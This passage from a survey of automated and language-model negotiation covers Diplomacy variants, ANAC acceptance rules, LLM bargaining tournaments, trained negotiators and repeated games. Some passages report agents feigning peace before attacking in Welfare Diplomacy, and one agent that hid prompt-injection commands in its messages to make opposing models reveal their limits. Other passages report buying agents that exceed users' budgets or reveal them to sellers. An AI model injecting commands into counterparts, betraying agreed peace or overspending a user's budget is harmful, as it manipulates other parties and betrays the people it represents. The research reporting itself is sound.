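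When the models could exchange messages, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points (p = 0.79), a difference that could easily be chance. Without messages, its lead was 3.1 points (p = 0.021). The researchers say this supports their idea that negotiated obligations had constrained o3.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the idea depends on whether o3's lead changed, and one significant and one insignificant result don't establish that. The reported p-values imply that the lead was about 2.5 points larger without messages, with a standard error of about 2.8, so it may not have changed. The comparison also measures only the gap between the two models, so if messages did narrow it, they may have helped Kimi-K2, whose threats worked well on Devstral-Small, rather than restrained o3.

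The same researchers have a method that could test willingness to settle much more directly. They can save a position and replay a single turn between 30 and 120 times, changing one thing, for about 1/80 of the cost of full games. If they added a real draw vote to the program, they could offer the same draw in the same position under different prompts, or with and without a history of broken promises, and count how often each model accepts.

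### Welfare Diplomacy

Two years before AI Diplomacy, another group changed the rules so that players had something to gain from peace. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, objected that the standard game is zero-sum and therefore rewards deception and betrayal. Their version keeps the map and the orders but ends after a fixed number of years with no winner. Each winter, a player receives

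Welfare Points = supply centers − units

and tries to collect as many as possible. A power with five centers and five units gets nothing that year. If it disbands four of the units it gets four points, and its neighbors can do the same without costing it anything. But one unit can't defend five centers.

Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified map with at least six players, peace can be stable under these rules if the players are ready to punish anyone who breaks it. Each player takes one neutral center, disbands in an agreed year and stays disarmed unless somebody attacks, in which case the others seize the attacker's centers. Disbanding earlier is better for everyone. The exception is an agreement to disband two years before the end. The victims of an attack may then have too little time to retaliate, and peace, like the promise of a draw, is worth keeping only while the other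 side still has something to lose.

The researchers then had language models play the full map for ten years, with seven copies of the same model in each game. They measured joint success by the geometric mean of the players' points per year:

(u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇)^(1/7)

This measure rewards equality. If all seven players average 3 points, the result is 3. If six average 4 and one gets nothing, the result is 0, although the total is higher.

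GPT-4 had the highest joint score, and both it and Claude 2.0 did better than random play, mainly by disarming together. Many of the other models did no better than random. GPT-4 players also took far fewer centers from one another than in standard Diplomacy, so how aggressively the model played depended heavily on the rules and the instructions that came with them.

All this was among copies of one model. To see what would happen if somebody cheated, the researchers built an exploiter that worked in three stages:

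1. It played peacefully, as GPT-4, until the other players had ten or fewer units between them or three years had passed.
2. It switched to an agent that Anthony and colleagues had trained for standard Diplomacy, and seized as many centers as it could.
3. Once it had more than ten centers, or with two years left, it went back to GPT-4, disarmed and collected points.

Even a single exploiter profited at everyone else's expense. Two exploiters took more of the map but had to share it, so the less successful one gained less. The models failed to defend obvious targets and kept disarming beside neighbors that were clearly attacking. Mukobi and colleagues describe the models as "extremely dovish and credulous" because they kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it had begun to fight.

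An example shows how cheating can raise a player's score. A peaceful player with five centers and one unit gets 4 points a year, or 40 over ten years. An exploiter might do the same for three years (12 points), spend three years fully armed (0 points), and then hold 11 centers with one unit for four years (40 points), for a total of 52. Suppose a failed attack would leave it with two centers and one unit for the last four years, for a total of 16. Attacking is then worthwhile if 52p + 16(1 − p) > 40, which requires a chance of success above two thirds. The other players can remove the incentive to attack by keeping enough units, and responding quickly enough, to push the chance of success below two thirds.

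GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 are now very old, and the researchers could afford only five games per condition, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would play. Their test is still a useful complement to joint scores, because agents that disarm for good reasons behave the same way as agents that disarm because they are too trusting until someone attacks.

A Diplomacy league run by the AI company Softmax in 2026 addresses some of these problems through its rules. Claude plays all seven powers, each with its own prompt. If nobody has won by the turn limit, each power scores its share of the centers, so an even outcome definitely exists and the players can work out what it is worth. They can also attach pledges to their messages, such as a promise to keep the peace or stay out of a province. The program checks these against the orders and marks every broken pledge on the map for all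 to see.

That makes it harder to deny a betrayal, but the betrayed player doesn't get a lost center back. The players also know one another only by country, such as France or Russia, and can't recognize an old partner in the next game, so a traitor's reputation lasts only until the current game ends. A player deciding whether to trust a pledge near the turn limit still has to consider what the other side would lose by breaking it.

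## Negotiating programs with an explicit rule for accepting offers

SearchBot's designers had to add a separate rule for draw votes, but programs that negotiate over prices and contracts usually have a rule for accepting offers from the start. Researchers can replace this rule without changing the rest of the program and measure the effect on the results.

### Bidding, modeling and accepting

Designers commonly divide a negotiating program into three parts. The bidding strategy chooses what to offer, the opponent model estimates what the other side wants, and the acceptance rule decides whether to take the current offer. Tim Baarslag's thesis, *What to Bid and When to Stop*, calls this the BOA architecture, after the parts' initials. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010, and its aims include better strategies for all three tasks (ANAC, 2026).

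Most of these programs negotiate by alternating offers. One side proposes a complete deal, and the other accepts it, walks away or makes a counteroffer, which cancels the first proposal. If neither side accepts or walks away, they keep taking turns until a deadline, which may be a number of rounds or a time limit. Each side privately rates every possible deal from 0 to 1. This rating, called utility, serves the same purpose as the draw value in chess, except that a negotiation has many possible compromises, each with its own value.

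Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, surveyed the acceptance rules then in use and found four basic kinds:

- Accept if the offer is worth at least as much as the bid the agent is about to make.
- Accept if the offer is worth at least as much as the agent's previous bid.
- Accept if the offer is worth at least a fixed threshold.
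- Accept any offer once a set time has passed.

The first was the most common. Designers often relax it with two parameters, so that the agent accepts when

α × (value of the offer) + β ≥ value of the agent's next bid

If an offer is worth 0.70 and the agent is about to ask for 0.75, the agent refuses under the plain rule (α = 1, β = 0). With α = 1.02 and β = 0.04, the left side is 0.754, so the agent accepts. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025) describes programs that negotiate cloud-computing contracts and compare offers with their own counteroffers in the same way. It also describes thresholds that fall as the deadline approaches. A user can instead state the rule in words. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports a negotiation over $100 in which a user told a language model to try giving up $42 and to accept $43 if the other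 side held firm. The model accepted $43 without trying $42.

The next-bid rule, under which an agent compares each offer with its own next bid, is convenient, but that bid may be far from what the agent can expect to get. An agent still asking for 0.9 when its opponent will never offer it more than 0.6 should take 0.6 before time runs out. Under the rule, it will refuse unless its bidding strategy has come down to 0.6 by then.

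Baarslag and colleagues therefore designed combined rules. The agent accepts any offer better than the bid it would make next, and near the deadline it also accepts an offer that compares well with recent ones. With 3.6 seconds left in a three-minute negotiation, for example, it accepts any offer at least as good as the best one from the previous 3.6 seconds. The opponent's recent offers serve as an estimate of those still to come. The agent always looks back over a period as long as the time remaining, so as the deadline approaches it has fewer offers to compare with and becomes easier to satisfy.

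### Testing 102 rules

To compare the rules, the researchers removed the built-in acceptance rules from the seven programs in the 2010 competition. They gave one rule at a time to three of the strongest programs, Agent K, Yushu and IAMhaggler, and had each negotiate with all seven. The opponents could make offers but couldn't accept any.

The negotiations took place in four settings, each played from both sides:

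- A buyer and a seller choose the features of a laptop. There are only 27 possible deals, and both secretly prefer a small screen.
- A bicycle maker and a parts supplier settle price, delivery, payment and returns. There are 180 possible deals, and their interests strongly conflict.
- England and Zimbabwe negotiate over tobacco control, with 576 possible deals. They conflict on two issues and have some shared preferences on the other three.
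- Two people with different tastes shop for groceries together, with 1,600 possible deals. Good joint deals exist but are hard to find.

Each of the 102 rules was tested in 2,520 negotiations, with every pairing repeated 15 times. Failure to agree was worth 0, so an agent's average result equals its agreement rate times the average value of its agreements.

| Acceptance rule | Agreement rate | Average value of agreements | Average value overall |
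|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.20 | 100% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.55 | 92% | 0.671 | 0.619 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.90 | 36% | 0.952 | 0.343 |
| Anything after 95% of the time | 100% | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Own next bid | 81% | 0.843 | 0.683 |
| Own next bid, with α = 1.02 and β = 0.04 | 89% | 0.830 | 0.737 |
| Combined, best recent offer, from 98% of the time | 100% | 0.764 | 0.762 |
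| Combined, average recent offer, from 99% of the time | 98% | 0.774 | 0.759 |
| Combined, best offer so far, from 99% of the time | 93% | 0.796 | 0.737 |

The combined rule that used the best recent offer scored highest, about 12% above the plain next-bid rule but only 3% above the relaxed version. A program could therefore get most of the gain by accepting offers that fell just short. The programs' original rules averaged a score of 0.737. Holding out for the best offer of the whole negotiation did no better than that, because the opponent often didn't repeat it.

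A threshold of 0.55 was the best fixed value on average, but the best value varied by setting. It was about 0.6 for the bicycle parts and between 0.7 and 0.8 for the groceries. For the laptop, any threshold up to 0.8 did equally well. An agent with one fixed threshold could therefore look stubborn in one negotiation and too compliant in another.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers scored failures. The plain next-bid rule failed to reach a deal 19% of the time, but it would have matched the best combined rule if each failure had been worth 0.42 instead of 0 and both rules had behaved as before. The setup also worked against stubborn rules, because no opponent could give in by accepting an offer. The experiment shows which rules work when any deal is better than none and only the agent under test can accept, not that agents should generally be more accommodating.

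### The value of the offers still to come

The combined rule roughly estimates the continuation value. Baarslag and Hindriks calculated it exactly for simple opponents using optimal stopping, the mathematics of deciding when to stop waiting for something better.

The assumption that the opponent's offers are random has some basis, because an opponent that doesn't know the agent's preferences can't tell which of its own acceptable deals the agent would like best. In the 2011 competition, only a quarter of the moves gave the other side a better offer than the one before.

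In a simple case, an offer is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, waiting carries no penalty, failed talks are worth 0, and the agent can't go back to an offer it has refused. If no offers remain, the continuation value is 0. If one remains, the agent should accept it whatever it is, and it will be worth 0.5 on average.

For longer negotiations, let v be the continuation value after the next offer. The next offer is worth less than v with probability v. In that case the agent refuses it and can expect v. With probability 1 − v the offer is worth more than v, and the agent accepts it. Such an offer is worth (1 + v)/2 on average, halfway between v and 1. The value of waiting for the next offer is therefore

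v′ = v × v + (1 − v) × (1 + v)/2 = (1 + v²)/2

Applying the formula repeatedly from v = 0 gives values of 0.5, 0.625, 0.695 and 0.742 for one, two, three and four offers still to come. The value is 0.861 with ten to come and 0.981 with a hundred. The agent should accept the current offer if it is at least as high as the value for the number of offers still to come. For example, it should refuse an offer of 0.65 with three more to come but accept it with two.

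A fixed threshold is worse, but often not by much. If the agent will see N offers and accepts the first one above a threshold a, it can expect

(1 − a^N) × (1 + a)/2

With two offers, the best fixed threshold is 1/3. It yields 0.593, compared with 0.625 for the optimal rule. With a hundred offers, the best fixed threshold yields 0.969, compared with 0.981. Adjusting the threshold therefore matters most when few offers remain.

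The continuation value also depends on how the values of possible deals are distributed. In the England–Zimbabwe setting, most deals have middling values. With one offer to come, the continuation value is 0.573, higher than in the uniform case because terrible offers are rare. With a hundred to come, it is only 0.934 because excellent offers are also rare.

Real opponents change their offers over time, so an agent has to predict future offers. Baarslag and Hindriks tried a statistical method that extrapolates from the offers so far. When the agent used these predictions directly, it overestimated how much opponents would concede and held out for too much. The researchers then assumed that future offers would be spread evenly between zero and a predicted maximum. With this more cautious forecast, the agent did better than the competition programs against opponents that conceded on a fixed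 schedule. The acceptance rule was the same in both cases, so even a mathematically optimal rule can make an agent refuse too often if its forecasts are bad.

### Outside options, delay and opponents that adapt

If failed talks have a reservation value of 0.4, the calculation begins with v = 0.4 instead of 0, and every later value is higher. If waiting for each further offer reduces the payoff by c, the formula becomes v′ = (1 + v²)/2 − c, which lowers the values.

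| Offers still to come | Basic case | No deal is worth 0.4 | Each further offer costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.580 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.668 | 0.551 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.602 |
| 4 | 0.742 | 0.762 | 0.631 |

With three offers to come, an agent that loses value by waiting should accept 0.65, while the other two should refuse it. As the number of offers grows, the basic value approaches 1, but if each wait deducts 0.05, the value never exceeds 1 − √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.684.

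In some negotiations, delay shrinks the value of a deal instead of imposing a fixed cost. The agent in *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) discounts the value of its own next bid for the delay before everyone could accept it, then compares the current offer with that discounted value. An earlier version of the agent won the social-welfare category of the ninth ANAC. Baarslag and colleagues point out that when the outside option also loses value over time, an agent may do best to walk away early.

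An opponent that adapts is a bigger problem, because the agent's own rule then affects the offers. On the last turn, an agent with no outside option accepts anything above zero. An opponent that knows this can wait until then and offer 0.01, instead of a random amount that averages 0.5. The continuation value before the last offer is then 0.01. An agent that uses the values above will refuse 0.6 with three offers to come and end up with almost nothing.

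A reservation value gives an agent some protection, since the opponent must offer at least that much to reach a deal. Making the last offer is better still, but with a real-time deadline, neither side may know which offer is the last. Baarslag and Hindriks tested their rule on opponents that took no account of the agent's bids or refusals, so the good results don't show that the rule is hard to exploit.

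### Learning to hold out

An agent can also learn when to accept an offer without being given an explicit rule. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network at Facebook to negotiate in English. Two players split five to seven items, which were books, hats and balls. The items were worth 10 points in total to each player, but neither player could see the other's values. When either player declared a deal, both separately entered the split they thought they had agreed on. They scored nothing if the entries conflicted or if they gave up, which they could do after ten turns.

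The first version imitated 5,808 conversations between people, and it was "overly willing to compromise". This was partly because a model that favors likely messages will accept too often, since there are far fewer ways to say yes than to make a counteroffer. Suppose people in some position accept 30% of the time, always with the word "deal", and otherwise use one of 20 equally common counteroffers. Each counteroffer has a probability of only 3.5%, so "deal" is the most likely message even though people usually refuse.

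Lewis and colleagues tried two remedies. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model practiced against a fixed copy of the imitator. The reward for each conversation was the model's points minus its running average, and training made choices that led to high rewards more likely. They kept the copy fixed because the models' language drifted away from English when both learned.

The other remedy was planning with "rollouts". Before each turn, the model generated ten possible messages, simulated five endings for each, and sent the message with the highest average score. The average score estimates the continuation value of each message, including an acceptance.

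| Version | Agreement with the imitator | Agreement with people | Points per deal with people | Points overall with people | Human partner's points overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 87.9% | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Rollouts | 92.9% | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Both | 94.4% | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

Both remedies increased the agreement rate with the imitator but reduced it with people. The model with both remedies often repeated the same demand in different words, and its conversations with people lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the imitator. The imitator tended to give in to the repeated demands, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

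The most stubborn version beat its human partners by 4.6 points to 4.2. But its own score was about the same as the imitator's 4.7, because its better deals only made up for the ones it lost. The two sides together scored 8.8 points, down from 10.5. The training therefore improved the model if the goal is to outscore the other party, but not if it is to collect points. Rollouts alone raised the model's own score to 5.2.

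The model reached impasses with people because it had learned from a partner that usually gave in, so it overestimated what it would gain by holding out. The reward didn't encourage this, since a failed negotiation scored zero. DORA's self-play in Diplomacy produced a similar mistake. Training with partners that walk away would address the cause more directly than adding a penalty for impasse.

The model also had no clear way to accept an offer. It sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues suggest it had learned that such openings usually came at the end of a conversation, when partners rarely bargained further. Alternating offers prevent this because accepting is a separate action that binds both sides.

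Even when agents have a separate action for accepting, their behavior can be hard to interpret. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), simulated apple farmers and banana farmers learned to trade. When the researchers let them accept offers directly, the apple farmers soon stopped proposing trades and only accepted the banana farmers' offers, though either group could have ended up in that role. The apple farmers accepted so often because the two groups had settled into a convention about who proposes, not because they were more agreeable.

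### The competition in 2025 and 2026

Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* that two programs, RUFL and SAC Agent, shared first place in the 2025 main league with a score of 0.399. SAC Agent uses reinforcement learning to set how fast it lowers its demands. If a program accepts any offer better than its own next bid, learning how fast to concede also determines when it accepts.

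In that league, one agent negotiated with several others in turn, and its score depended on the whole set of deals. In one scenario, a job hunter negotiated with a series of employers and kept the best offer, so each deal they secured became the reservation value for the next negotiation.

The leading programs differed in how they accounted for possible later deals. RUFL built a tree of them, assigned probabilities to them, and cut the tree off at a certain depth to save time. SAC Agent acted as if there would be no further deals. This avoided a lot of computation, and several programs struggled with the huge number of combinations. Ignoring later deals should make an agent worse at deciding when to settle, but it does little harm for the job hunter, because taking a deal now doesn't prevent a better one later.

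In the 2025 supply-chain league, programs ran simulated factories and negotiated with many partners at once. For the second year in a row, the winners relied on rules of thumb for that market rather than elaborate models of their opponents. AS0, which won the longer track, set its minimum prices from expected production and storage costs, which amounts to calculating a reservation value for each contract. In the shorter track, the previous year's winner still had the highest score, 1.0915, but the three joint winners were within 0.0023 of it. These scores are too close to show which acceptance rule is best.

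In 2026 the main league rewarded deception as well as good deals. According to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), the first part of an agent's score was

(value of the deal − reservation value) / (value of the best possible deal − reservation value)

An impasse and a deal worth exactly the reservation value both scored 0 on this part. The two agents also divided one extra point according to how accurately each had estimated the other's preferences, so an agent gained by hiding its own. Agents with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, received 0.8 and 0.2 points.

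Under the rules, the extra point didn't depend on reaching a deal, so it gave an agent no direct reason either to accept the current offer or to let the talks fail. It could still affect the decision to carry on, because every further bid gives the other side more evidence about what the agent wants. Because of the extra point, an agent could also do well overall without being good at deciding when to settle.

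ANAC announced the winners in Bremen on August 20, 2026. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) gives the season's frozen leaderboard, which is separate from the final standings. ChangAgent was first with 5,154 points, AgentNexus_2.0 was second with 5,092, and the default program scored 1,245. These totals come from 25,600 negotiations between programs. ANAC's *HAN* (2026) describes another league in the competition, in which programs negotiated with people. It followed a pilot with 1,456 negotiations the year before.

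## Language models that bargain: agreeing too readily or failing to close

Unlike the programs in ANAC, a language model has no separate rule for when to accept an offer. It reads the conversation so far and writes its next message, which may be an acceptance. Researchers have to study hundreds of finished negotiations to infer how readily it settles, and their conclusions depend a great deal on what they count.

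### Four measures of settlement

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had models haggle over the price of a product. The models could chat freely, but only separate commands to make, accept or reject an offer were binding, which avoided the confusion that Facebook's early negotiator caused. Studies of this kind use four main measures:

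- The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal.
- The share of the surplus is the part of the bargaining range that one side wins. If the seller's limit is s, the buyer's limit is b and the price is p, the buyer's share is (b − p) / (b − s) and the seller gets the rest.
- The violation rate is the share of negotiations in which a party accepts a deal worse than its reservation value.
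- The rate of avoidable impasse is the share of failures among negotiations that had a bargaining range.

In the house sale from the first section, a price of $228,000 gives the buyer 70% of the surplus and the seller 30%.

The agreement rate alone is misleading, because refusing is correct when there is no bargaining range. The three imaginary agents below each negotiate 600 times, with a bargaining range in 400 cases and none in the other 200.

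| Agent | Deals where a range existed | Deals where none existed | Agreement rate | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to everything | 400 | 200 | 100% | 67% |
| Careful | 380 | 0 | 63% | 97% |
| Careless | 280 | 100 | 63% | 63% |

The careful and careless agents have the same agreement rate, but the careless one misses 120 good deals and makes 100 that leave at least one party worse off than no deal would.

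The share of the surplus has a different weakness, because it covers only completed deals. A buyer who closes one negotiation in ten and wins 95% of the surplus in it scores 95%, but averages only 9.5% over all ten. For negotiations that had a bargaining range, multiplying the share by the agreement rate gives a fairer figure, as in the test of acceptance rules.

### A tournament among five models

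Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament with GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model bought from and sold to all five, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted the first price, and the talks could last ten rounds. Neither side knew the other's limit or whether a bargaining range existed. The results for the 400 products with a range were as follows:

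| Model | Agreement rate as buyer | Share of surplus as buyer | Agreement rate as seller | Share of surplus as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 47.2% | 95.6% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 44.9% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 94% | 35.1% | about 92% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 34.1% | 95.2% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 24.3% | 94.9% | 57.6% |

o3 won the most per deal and also closed the most deals, both as a buyer and as a seller, although a tough bargainer would be expected to close fewer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. In an average round, it then gave up 55% of the remaining gap between its asking price and its limit, more than any other seller. With a limit of $100, that would mean asking about $304, then $192, then $141. Opening high and then conceding a lot left room for a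 deal with almost any buyer, and buyers who gave in early paid more.

As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67% of its remaining room per round, more than any other buyer, and its talks were the shortest. It still had the lowest agreement rate, so a model that concedes readily doesn't necessarily close more deals. It did better on expensive products, where the range was wider and mistakes mattered less. As a seller, it closed about as many deals as the others, so "too accommodating" describes only its behavior as a buyer.

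Five models are too few to show which habit caused which result. Bergemann and colleagues also gave every model the same detailed advice, including to open aggressively, make smaller and smaller concessions, and be prepared to leave. The tournament therefore measures how well the models carried out a given strategy, and they may bargain differently without one.

When no price fell within both sides' limits, the models nearly always refused to make a deal, but some gave way when o3 was the buyer. GPT-4.1 sold to it below its own limit in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while o3 never did so when selling to a copy of itself. The sellers could see their limits but yielded to a persistent buyer. A study that counted only agreements would have recorded each of these losses as a success.

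### Warm and dominant negotiators

Instructions can also change how often the same model settles. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

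GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and competitiveness. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals in all the scenarios. They also earned more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, although fewer per completed deal. Agents with more dominant prompts earned more per deal but created less value for the two sides together, and they weren't reliably better or worse at reaching agreement. These effects were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but with so many negotiations, even small effects can be significant.

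The lower earnings per deal don't prove that warm agents gave too much away. Suppose a cold agent meets ten opponents, closes with the seven easiest and earns 6 points from each. A warm agent gets the same from those seven and also closes with two difficult opponents for 3 points each. It averages 5.3 points per deal instead of 6, but earns 48 points in total instead of 42.

The prompt with the best combined results told the agent to prepare by setting an acceptable price range and a walk-away point, or reservation value, and by working out what the other side probably wanted. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition, and claimed more value than 93% of the other agents.

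Another agent claimed the most value of all by using prompt injection. It hid commands in its messages that made opponents reveal what they would accept, and then objected to anything worse. Vaccaro and colleagues also had agents rate their opponents, and this one ranked in the bottom 4%. Its success shows that a language model, unlike a chess engine or an ANAC program, can have a sensible limit and still lose its bargaining power, because an opponent's messages can make it disclose that limit.

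### Buying and selling for people

In December 2025, Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and each employee got a $100 budget. The agents then bargained on Slack for a week without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

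The employees carried out the deals from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median price was only $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. As in the tournament, the more capable model closed more deals and got better prices.

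People represented by Haiku didn't notice that they got worse deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant perfectly fair, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people represented by Opus rated theirs 4.05. Someone whose agent accepts a poor price sees a completed sale but can't tell what a better agent would have got.

Some employees had asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. This seems to contradict the competition's results, but an experiment with 69 people could easily miss an effect that shows up over 120,000 negotiations, and the models were different. The agents listed more than 500 items, and most found no buyer. These weren't necessarily all impasses, because in many cases nobody may have wanted the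 item at a price its owner would take.

An agent in a market also has to decide whether to wait for someone else's offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, tested AI assistants that received proposals from several businesses. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. The result least biased toward the first proposal came from GPT-4.1 hiring a contractor, and it still chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

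Taking the first proposal can mean missing a better one when proposals differ in quality. If each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, the first is worth 0.5 on average and the best of three is worth 0.75. An assistant that never waits acts as if its continuation value, the value it can expect from waiting for more proposals, were zero. Businesses that know an assistant takes the first proposal have more reason to reply quickly than to offer a good price.

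*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) describes two ways an agent can agree to a bad purchase. It may exceed its user's budget, which does most harm to people with little money, or it may pay too much within a generous budget, often after revealing that budget when the seller asks early on. This overpayment breaks no limit and counts toward the agreement rate, so it shows up only in the share of the surplus. Some agents instead kept haggling after the seller had stated a firm final price. If that price really is final, the agent gains nothing by continuing and should accept or leave.

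### Training a model to negotiate

Researchers often blame excessive agreement on the training that turns a language model into a helpful, polite assistant. Bergemann and colleagues suggest this, as do Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The explanation is plausible, but neither group compared a model's bargaining before and after such training. Both did measure the effects of then training a model to negotiate.

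Liu and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3-30B to bargain as a buyer. In one negotiation before training, it had a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70. It opened at $50, and when the seller asked for $60, it immediately offered its entire budget.

The seller was another copy of the same model, which the simulator prevented from selling below cost. With a budget B, a seller's cost C and a final price P, the buyer's reward for a deal was

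R = (B − P) / |B − C|

A failed negotiation scored 0, and offering more than the budget ended the talks with a score of −1. The agreement rate went through four stages over 60 rounds of training:

1. In rounds 0 to 12, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers.
2. In rounds 12 to 20, its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away, and the agreement rate reached its lowest point.
3. In rounds 20 to 30, it raised its opening offers a little and closed more deals.
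4. In rounds 30 to 60, it lowered them again but kept the agreement rate near 90%, because it had become better at keeping the seller talking and conceding gradually.

Anyone who had stopped training at round 20 would have concluded that rewarding profit makes a model stubborn. The table compares the finished buyer with other buyers on new products. All of them faced the kind of seller the finished buyer had trained with.

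| Buyer | Agreement rate | Share of surplus in deals | Budget violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 73.4% | 23.9% | 10.4% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.1% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 84.4% | 42.9% | 0.8% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 91.2% | 37.0% | 0.2% | 0.34 |

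The untrained buyer offered its limit too soon and also failed to reach a deal in more than a quarter of its negotiations, so the same model can both concede too readily and fail to close. Training corrected both problems. GPT-5.4 with reasoning reached agreement almost exactly as often as the trained buyer but won about half as much of the surplus.

Against a stronger seller, the trained buyer earned more but reached an impasse more often. When GPT-5.4 was selling, the trained buyer closed 75.0% of deals with an average reward of 0.41, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91.4% with an average reward of 0.18. If the whole surplus in each negotiation counts as 1, the seller's average gain was roughly 0.34 against the trained buyer and 0.73 against GPT-5.4. Holding out was clearly right for the buyer, but it reduced the combined gain from 0.91 to 0.75. Liu and colleagues didn't report what happens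 when both sides are trained this way, and two such agents might fail to agree much more often.

Sellers can learn in a similar way. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses nearly the same reward for a seller with three possible buyers, and also records whether the seller sells to the buyer with the largest budget. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), where the seller has several items as well as several buyers, the share of items sold fell during the first 20 steps of training, then recovered as the seller learned to make better counteroffers. GPT-5.4 sold the most items of the models not trained on this task, but it accepted some poor offers and earned less than it could have.

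Bergemann and colleagues got a different result when they rewarded profit. They trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself, then practiced against GPT-4.1 for a reward that included their share of the surplus. After imitation, the larger model's agreement rate as a seller with GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%, although every negotiation had a price both sides could accept. After practice for reward, the rate rose to 99.0%. The model's share of the surplus rose sharply after imitation, then fell back to about its starting level after practice.

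Bergemann and colleagues describe the second stage, practice, as eroding the gains from the first, imitation, but that depends on the model. If impasses count as zero, the larger seller won about 38% of the available surplus before training, at most about 34% after imitation, because it closed so few deals, and about 40% after practice. Holding out so often had been a mistake, which the reward corrected. For the smaller model as a buyer, imitation raised the share from about 12% to 28%. After practice it won only 20.4% of the surplus in completed deals, so it would have done worse than after imitation even if it had closed every deal.

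The reward also gave the model little reason to learn to refuse bad deals, because walking away and accepting a deal beyond its own limit both scored 0 for surplus. When the smaller model was selling to o3-mini and no price was acceptable to both sides, it made a bad deal 4.0% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after practice. Liu and colleagues penalized offers above the budget, and their buyer almost stopped making them within a few rounds of training. The two experiments used different models and opponents, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. But they show that a reward for profit can make a model either hold out or give in, depending on how the reward scores failures and what the practice partner will accept.

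### Returning to cooperation after a betrayal

Countries, companies and long-running AI agents often meet again, unlike a buyer and a seller who may deal with each other only once. For them, settling can mean making peace after one side has broken an agreement. The usual test of this is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

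In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. Each player earned 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every later round.

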